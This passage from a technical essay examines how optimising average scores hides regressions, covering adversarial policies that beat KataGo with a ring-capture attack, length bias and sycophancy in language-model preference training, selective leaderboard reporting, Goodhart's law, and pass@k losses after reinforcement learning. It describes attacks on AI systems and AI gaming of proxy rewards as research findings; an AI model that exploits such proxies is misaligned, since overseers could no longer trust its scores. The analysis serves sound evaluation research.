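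The human games were less informative about this because AlphaStar played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games do not directly measure how well it would perform against someone who could study it over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted in DeepMind's post, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. They froze KataGo, had the adversary play against it, and trained only on the adversary's moves. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against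 versions that searched more deeply.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, then trained a new adversary. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the rule, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

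The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

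Ordinary win rates could not have revealed KataGo's weakness against the adversary, because hardly anyone plays the way the adversary does. If one game in a thousand were against the adversary, its wins could lower KataGo's overall win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Nash averaging would overcorrect for this. Suppose the pool contains only KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, and KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. All three would score zero, so KataGo would rate no higher than the amateur.

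The attack demonstrates a hidden weakness, but the published results do not establish that the weakness grew with training. The closest evidence comes from testing the adversary, at various stages of its own training, against three versions of KataGo. Attacks that worked on the latest version also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a very early one. Attacks that worked on the very early version mostly failed on the later two. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own vulnerabilities. The early version may have been safe from the ring attack, or it may have needed a differently tuned adversary. Finding out would require training a new adversary against each version, with the same amount of computation, and comparing the win rates.

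The one clear regression came from the hand-written rule against passing. With the rule, KataGo beat the first adversary in all 1,000 games and was about as strong as before, winning 46% of games against KataGo without the rule. But in some Go positions, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The rule forced KataGo to move and lose them. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat this version, but it lost to the version without the rule.

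### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a longer period of this training and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

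| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round defender, another adversary won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Each defender also learned to beat the attacks it had trained on, so a test that used only those attacks would have overstated how well it could defend itself.

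Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot is unlikely to discover it. If they are right, KataGo never learned to defend against the ring attack, rather than learning the skill and then losing it.

### Win rates between language models

Developers also compare language models by win rate, with a person or another model as the judge. This win rate averages over prompts and judges as well as opposing models, and averaging over any of them can hide a loss.

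An average win rate doesn't separate quality from length, and judges often prefer the longer of two answers even when it is no better. Suppose a new version's lower quality adds −0.2 to the log-odds that a judge prefers it, and its greater length adds 0.5. The new version wins 57% of comparisons but would win only 45% at equal length. Reinforcement learning on such preferences can raise the win rate by making answers longer while their content gets worse.

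The usual correction is to estimate the effect of length statistically and remove it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a model that predicts the judge's choice from the two systems, the prompt and the difference in length, then calculates the win rate with that difference set to zero. The adjusted rankings agreed better with those of Chatbot Arena, but this is only partial reassurance because the Arena's visitors may also favour long answers. A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, so the correction may also remove some of the real improvement.

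### Raters who disagree

In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from many people's choices without information about who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard preference learning then combines conflicting preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

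A property of Elo explains why. The standard method gives each answer a score $r_i$ and uses the same kind of formula as Elo to predict which answer a rater will choose. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that when such scores fit the data as well as possible, the predicted and actual preferences have the same total for every item:

$$\sum_j \hat p_{ij} = \sum_j p_{ij} ,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is now the share of raters who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores. The scores must therefore rank answers by the right side, which is the Borda count, provided that raters compare every pair equally often. The mean rank that Gruslys and colleagues proposed for Atari is the same rule with games as the voters.

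An average win rate leaves out how much each person cares, which can hurt minorities. Imagine that 90% of raters have no food allergies and slightly prefer recipes without an allergy warning, while the other 10% need the warning. The reward model learns to score recipes without the warning more highly. A policy trained on that reward drops the warnings and wins 90% of comparisons with its predecessor. Most users save a line of reading, but those with allergies lose information they need. If all raters had the same preferences, how often their choices differed would hint at how close two answers were. When groups with different preferences are pooled, a 90/10 split could mean a mild preference that everyone shares or a serious conflict between two groups.

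The ranking by average win rate also depends on which answers the developers include. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If the developers compare only X and Y, X wins 60% to 40%. If they include Z, Y has the higher average win rate, 70% to X's 60%, because all raters prefer Y to Z but only 60% prefer X to Z.

| Answer | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
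|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y comes first, although most raters prefer X to Y. A Borda count can therefore rank the minority's first choice above the majority's. Here it does so only because the comparison includes Z, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without Z, X would win by 60% to 40%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of just one, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. Another option is to train for the group that fares worst. The thumbs-up signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic also pooled many users' reactions into one reward.

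### Public leaderboards

According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts. They therefore determine the mix of topics, and the paper warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there. A model could get worse at a subject few visitors ask about, and its rating would not noticeably change.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which gives an expected win rate of 64% against an opponent of equal ability. Tests on the real leaderboard also produced gains, even with identical or nearly identical models.

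Part of this gain is luck. Each rating contains random error, and the best of ten normally distributed scores lies about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Publishing only the best score breaks the rating method's assumption that the results are an unbiased sample. If the versions really differ, the company also selects the one that best suits the Arena's visitors, even if it does worse elsewhere. An apparent improvement over last year's model may then reflect only more private attempts.

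Better rating methods exist, but they have not replaced Elo. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo is still widely used, including on Chatbot Arena, even though it contains no information about tasks. A vote on a poem counts the same as a vote on a tax question, and the rating does not show which task each vote was for.

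## Why does optimising an average produce losses, and when does it not?

Optimising an average is likely to reduce performance on rare tasks only if they compete with routine tasks for something limited, such as a worker's energy or the probability that a model tries a particular method. Without that competition, a policy could get better at routine tasks and stay as good as before at rare ones, leaving no loss for the average to hide. Four accounts of this competition, one from economics and three from computer science, differ mainly in what is limited.

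### Rewarded and unrewarded effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school can measure exam results much more easily than curiosity, so a bonus for exam results may lead teachers to spend more time on drill and less on discussion.

Whether this happens depends on how the tasks affect each other. Let $C$ be the teacher's personal cost of effort, with drill as task 1 and discussion as task 2. Write $C_{12}$ for how much an extra hour of drill adds to the burden of another hour of discussion, and $C_{22}$ for how quickly discussion becomes tiring by itself. Each extra hour of drill then displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ hours of discussion. If an hour of drill is worth $B_1$ to the school and an hour of discussion $B_2$, a bonus for drill can help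 only if

$$B_1 > B_2 \, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}} .$$

Suppose an hour of drill displaces 0.8 hours of discussion, and discussion is worth 1.5 times as much per hour as drill. Each added hour of drill then displaces discussion worth 1.2 hours of drill, so the school would do better to pay a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom could therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

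If $C_{12}$ is negative, however, work on one task makes the other easier, so a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract that leaves things out because a complete one would be too costly or impossible to write. The comparison is useful but limited, because a neural network doesn't get tired and its skills don't necessarily compete for its parameters. Further training can also overwrite a network's skill, whereas a teacher who stops leading discussions still knows how to lead them.

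A task with a small reward may lose only part of its share of capacity. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI agent that values both its firm's profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. The agent diverts capacity to the proxy until the profit lost by diverting another unit would offset the gain in score. Optimising an average works similarly if rare tasks have a small weight rather than none.

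### Goals that the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens to goals that a proxy leaves out entirely. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes share a limited resource, so once it is used up, more of one means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of them.

If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score.

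Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Here are some illustrative numbers, assuming no attribute can be negative.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
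|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises and then falls below where it started. Diversity and well-being fall throughout, so if the designers protect either one, there is a hidden regression under Lin's definition well before true utility starts to fall.

The end state isn't always worse than the start. If the system had started with values of 1, 1, 3 and 3, much of the resource would have been unused, and true utility would have risen from 8 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold:

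- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.) Diminishing returns can produce this, if further gains in an attribute add less and less utility for the resource they use.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

Test scores usually fail the second condition because accuracy can't go below zero. On the test with 900 routine and 100 rare tasks, failing every rare task would lower overall accuracy by 7 points. The harm to users could be much greater, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

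The theorem about omitted attributes doesn't apply directly to an average over all tasks, because that average includes the rare ones. But giving rare tasks a small weight can still cause a large loss in rare skill. Suppose routine and rare skill both start at 7.07 and draw on a shared resource, so that their squares can't add up to more than 100. Maximising an average with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 raises routine skill to 9.94 and lowers rare skill to 1.10, while the average rises from 7.07 to 9.06. Rare skill stays above zero because its first units use very little of the resource.

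Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when an incomplete proxy helps. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small gains in the proxy raise true utility, provided that the system doesn't waste resources. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being each have 0.07. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal, and optimising the same proxy further lowers true utility. They therefore argue that designers should keep revising the reward as the situation changes.

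This is a theory about perfect competition for a resource. It doesn't establish that the skills of a trained network compete in this way.

### Why the true reward rises first and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consist of states, actions and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy $\pi$ can be described by how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less:

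$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a) .$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward: $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$.

Each policy corresponds to a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. The faces exist because the environment limits which frequencies are possible. For example, an agent can't spend time in a room without first walking there. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

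If the true reward and the proxy point in directions less than 90° apart, then moving in the proxy's direction inside the shape also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, the proxy is $x$ and the true reward is $x + y$, so the angle between them is 45°. The environment's constraints are $2x + y \le 6$ and $y \ge -2$.

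| | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First face | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Final corner | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Up to the first face, raising $x$ does not reduce $y$. After that, each unit increase in $x$ reduces $y$ by two units, so the true reward falls. Each later turn takes the policy further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall more likely as optimisation continues.

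The same argument can apply to rare tasks if the average reward over all tasks is the proxy and the reward on the rare tasks is the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues didn't test that case.

The normalised drop height measures how far the true reward falls, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. It is the highest true reward reached at any level of optimisation minus the true reward at full optimisation. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.7, the drop height is 0.1. The experiments varied optimisation pressure by changing how strongly the training favoured random behaviour.

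"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested four kinds of small environment: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. Each run drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it with another random reward. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward fell after its peak in 19.3% of them. Because this figure counts drops of any size and comes from random rewards in small environments, it doesn't estimate how often developers' rewards fail. But it does show that an imperfect proxy need not cause a loss, since about four-fifths of the experiments had no drop.

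Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. The developer supplies $\theta$, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert .$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. On the right, $M R_1$ is the part of the proxy $R_1$ that can affect the ranking of policies. In the two-dimensional example, the gain per unit of distance is 1 before the first face and 0.45 along it. When $\theta$ is 45°, the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the face, where the true reward peaks.

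The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops early enough to prevent a drop under any true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If the true reward in the example had been $x - y$, also 45° from the proxy, stopping at the face would have given a true reward of 3 instead of 6. The rule also needs a reliable value for $\theta$. If the developer sets it too low, the loss can be as bad as with no rule.

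### Strategies that share a fixed amount of probability

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, applies the idea of competition to language models trained with verifiable rewards. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and has not had peer review. In Liu's model, a policy draws one of several solution strategies at random, with the same probabilities for every problem. If it draws strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$, its chance of solving the problem is

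$$p_x = \sum_j w_j \, q_{xj} .$$

Suppose strategy A always solves problems 1 to 3 and never problem 4, while strategy B solves only problem 4.

| Mix of A and B | Problems 1–3, each | Problem 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 100/0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |

Training favours A because A earns a reward on three problems out of four. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the probability of each strategy after training for a time $\tau$ is proportional to $w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j}$, where $w_{0,j}$ is its starting probability and $f_j$ its average success. With $f_A = 0.75$ and $f_B = 0.25$, the mix of A and B reaches 90/10 at $\tau \approx 4.4$. Success on problem 4 falls by two points for each point the average rises.

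Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises average success lowers success on at least one problem. The strategies' probabilities add up to 1, so making some strategies more likely makes others less likely, and success falls on the problems that only those others can solve. This holds for any training algorithm that only changes the strategies' probabilities.

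No harmless improvement exists exactly when every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted total. In the example, weighting problems 1 to 3 by 1 and problem 4 by 3 gives both strategies a total of 3. Any mix of the two also totals 3, so a gain on any problem requires a loss on another.

The appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which contradicts the assumption that some problems have only one route. The short proof doesn't need the appendix's assumption, so the main result still holds. A little overlap between strategies doesn't prevent the losses either. If A solved problem 4 one time in five, moving from a 50/50 split to 90/10 in favour of A would still cut success on it from 0.60 to 0.28.

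It is less clear how well Liu's model describes real language models. Liu didn't train one, and nobody has established that language models' strategies are exclusive in this sense. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend what a language model is able to solve follows largely from assuming that the strategies and their success rates never change. Liu also uses the model to explain why a base language model can overtake its trained successor when both get many attempts at each problem, and argues that if strategies are exclusive, preventing every loss would also prevent any gain.

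### When every skill can improve

The simplest exception occurs when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. If A could also solve problem 4 reliably, making A more likely would cause no losses.

Improvement without losses doesn't require a strategy that is best at every problem. In a counterexample from Liu's paper, two specialists and a near-generalist are each best at one problem.

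| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Near-generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If training lowers the probability of each of the two specialists from 30% to 10% and raises that of the near-generalist from 40% to 80%, success rises from 95.4% to 95.8% on problems 1 and 2, and from 70% to 90% on problem 3. Success rises on problems 1 and 2 because the near-generalist, though slightly worse than the best specialist on each, is better than the mix of specialists it replaces.

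Training may cause a loss even when it could raise the average without one. If the same three strategies start with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, Liu's idealised training still shifts probability to the near-generalist. By the time the near-generalist's probability reaches 80%, success on problem 1 has fallen from 98.6% to 96.6%, because training has mostly replaced the specialist that was best at that problem.

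Skills can also improve together if training makes the strategies themselves better and doesn't shift the mix too far. Suppose that arithmetic slips limit both A and B to a 60% success rate on the problems they can solve. At a 50/50 mix, the policy solves each problem 30% of the time. If training reduces the slips enough to raise both rates to 90%, and shifts the mix to 60/40, success rises to 54% on problems 1 to 3 and 36% on problem 4. With a 90/10 mix, success on problem 4 would instead fall to 9%, despite the improvement in B.

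There is some evidence of shared improvement in practice, such as Tülu 3's gains in several skills at once and Fedus and colleagues' results on Pong.

A policy can also avoid the trade-off by choosing a method to suit each problem. If it used A for problems 1 to 3 and B for problem 4, it would solve all four. Liu proves that if each problem had its own separate policy, as each game does in the usual Atari experiments, idealised training would never lower success on any of them. Real language models fall between the two extremes because they read the prompt before answering but use the same parameters for every prompt. Liu's mechanism should therefore matter most where a model can't tell which method a problem needs.

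### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a breakdown, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four variants. By their definition, losing problem 4 is a Goodhart effect if the developers were using the average as a proxy for something else, such as reliability on every problem, but not if their goal was the highest average over the four problems.

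In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest proxy score also selects for lucky errors. If the goal and the error vary equally and independently around zero, a system that scores 4 on the proxy is expected to score only 2 on the goal. This explains why a chatbot version chosen for its high rating may disappoint, but it doesn't explain a fall, because 2 is still above average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. When they are common enough, pushing the proxy further can harm the goal.

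In the **extremal** type, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. This type best fits the geometric account, in which the two rewards rise together until the policy reaches a face and may then diverge. It also fits the second half of the recommendation example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sudden. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that further training is safe.

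In **causal** Goodhart, two quantities are correlated because they share a cause, so raising one without that cause needn't raise the other. Across many models, better general training might raise both the average and success on problem 4, so the average would predict success on that problem. Shifting probability from B to A raises the average without better general training, and success on problem 4 falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length alone produces longer answers that are no better.

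In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker is one example, because the employer's bonus gives the worker a reason to pursue the measure. Companies that test many private versions on a leaderboard and publish only the best score are another. None of the three accounts from computer science needs an adversary, since a policy can lose a skill simply because training rewarded something else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects because the models in its experiments couldn't deliberately manipulate the reward model, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that can.

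## Do language models solve fewer problems in many tries after reinforcement learning?

Several studies have found that a language model trained with verifiable rewards beats its base model on the first try but solves fewer problems when both get hundreds of tries. They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves a problem. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Averaged over $N$ problems,

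$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

With $k=1$, this is first-try accuracy. With a large $k$, it measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within that many tries.

In Liu's example, strategy A solves problems 1 to 3 and strategy B solves only problem 4. As training shifts the mix towards A, the model solves more problems on average in a single try, but it can solve fewer in many tries because it becomes less likely to use B.

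| Mix of A and B | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.999 |
| 90/10 | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.913 |

After training, first-try accuracy rises, but the average chance of solving a problem within ten tries falls from 0.999 to 0.913. All of that loss comes from problem 4, which the trained policy solves within ten tries only 65% of the time. The trained policy's average is higher than the original policy's at two tries but lower at three, a reversal known as a crossover.

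Researchers don't know $p_i$, so they sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate for $k=5$ is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41, and that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. It works only for $k$ up to $n$, so a claim about 1,000 tries needs at least 1,000 answers per problem.

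### The finding that started the debate

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to a hard American competition (AIME 2024).

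The trained models led at one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of tries, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. Two models trained with other recipes led by up to nearly 30% on AIME 2024 when given few tries, but their base models still overtook them as $k$ rose. Within a single training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

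Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones. In their analysis, the base model could already produce the solutions that the trained model gave. Six RLVR algorithms performed about equally well. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the model could solve. According to their slides, the paper was a runner-up for a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most later work on the question responds to it.

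### Lucky answers, longer training and harder problems

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and it is more likely to do so at least once when it has many tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt only if both the written reasoning and the final answer are correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, and they confirmed its reliability with manual checks. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every budget up to 1,024 tries.

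Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's success on these problems, but there are too few of them to be conclusive. Programming is a better test because code that passes every unit test is rarely a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern there.

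Wen and colleagues also prove that training can favour correct reasoning even when the reward checks only the answer. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers with correct reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, and faulty reasoning does so with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the expected scores are

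$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning and } \ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for faulty reasoning.}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes correct reasoning more likely. But the proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, $\sigma$ is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. This usually happens on very hard problems, where a loss of coverage is most likely.

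Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a range of problems. Nvidia trained ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for much longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, Nvidia's researchers found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL and other models question by question, usually with 1,024 to 8,192 tries. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the base model did.

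| Trained model | Parameters | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 16 | 23 |

Chance accounts for some questions in each column, because a model that rarely solves a question may miss it in one round of sampling. But if the two models were equally good, the two counts would be about the same, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 48 and 175. The larger models still solve at least 97% of the questions that their base models solved.

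Longer training did extend coverage on a few tasks. ProRL solved more questions than the base model at every number of tries tested on three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. On another version, ProRL solved 96% of questions on the first try, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one try but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

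Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR can create a new ability by making each step of a long solution more reliable. If a problem needs five independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that probability rises to 17%. In their experiments, models trained only on single operations in invented algebraic systems became able to solve problems with two to five operations.

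Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of tries. In the five-step example, the model solves the problem within eight tries 2% of the time before training and 77% of the time afterwards. Given 2,000 tries, the untrained model would solve it 99% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a problem as solvable only if at least one of eight tries succeeds, while Yue and colleagues allow hundreds of tries, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as solvable. Both groups report that training can make a model worse at some problems.

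### Which crossovers are real?

People on both sides of this debate have usually accepted a crossover when they saw one on a graph. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, a paper from September 2026, instead tests the difference between the trained and base models on the same problems:

$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k^{\text{RL}} - \text{pass@}k^{\text{base}} .$$

Yang draws a 95% confidence band around the whole curve at once, and treats a crossover as supported only if the band is entirely above zero at some budget and entirely below zero at a larger one. Separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish this, because the estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers.

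Yang tested nine public RLVR checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. The curves of six checkpoints crossed, including all four that Yang retested from Yue and colleagues' study. Only one checkpoint, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, met the test for a supported crossover, and it did so narrowly. Its band dropped below zero at 114 tries, by less than 0.1 percentage points. No checkpoint met the test after Yang corrected for the number of tests.

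This is weak evidence against a loss. Yang estimates that a test of this size would have only a 21% chance of detecting a loss like the one ProRL seemed to have, and that raising the chance to 80% would take 8,000 problems. The four retested checkpoints also changed in the direction Yue and colleagues reported. Their graphs may well have shown real losses, but 1,000 problems were too few to confirm them.

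The token limit mattered a great deal. An answer that reaches the limit before stating a result counts as wrong, and base models often write longer or less orderly answers. The effect appears with DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at one try | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
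| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Supported |

The 8,000-token limit hid the crossover, and more than half of DeepScaleR's apparent lead disappeared once the base model had enough tokens to finish its answers. A token limit can also favour the base model. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL improved first-try accuracy, with no statistically supported loss at any number of tries. With a 2,000-token limit, which cut off 61% to 82% of their answers and half of the base model's, both did significantly worse than the base model at every number of tries up to 64.

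Yang then built a cleaner test from 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. Each model answered every problem 128 times, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Trained model | Lead at one try | Lead at 128 tries | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, between 11 and 61 tries |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, between 12 and 63 tries |
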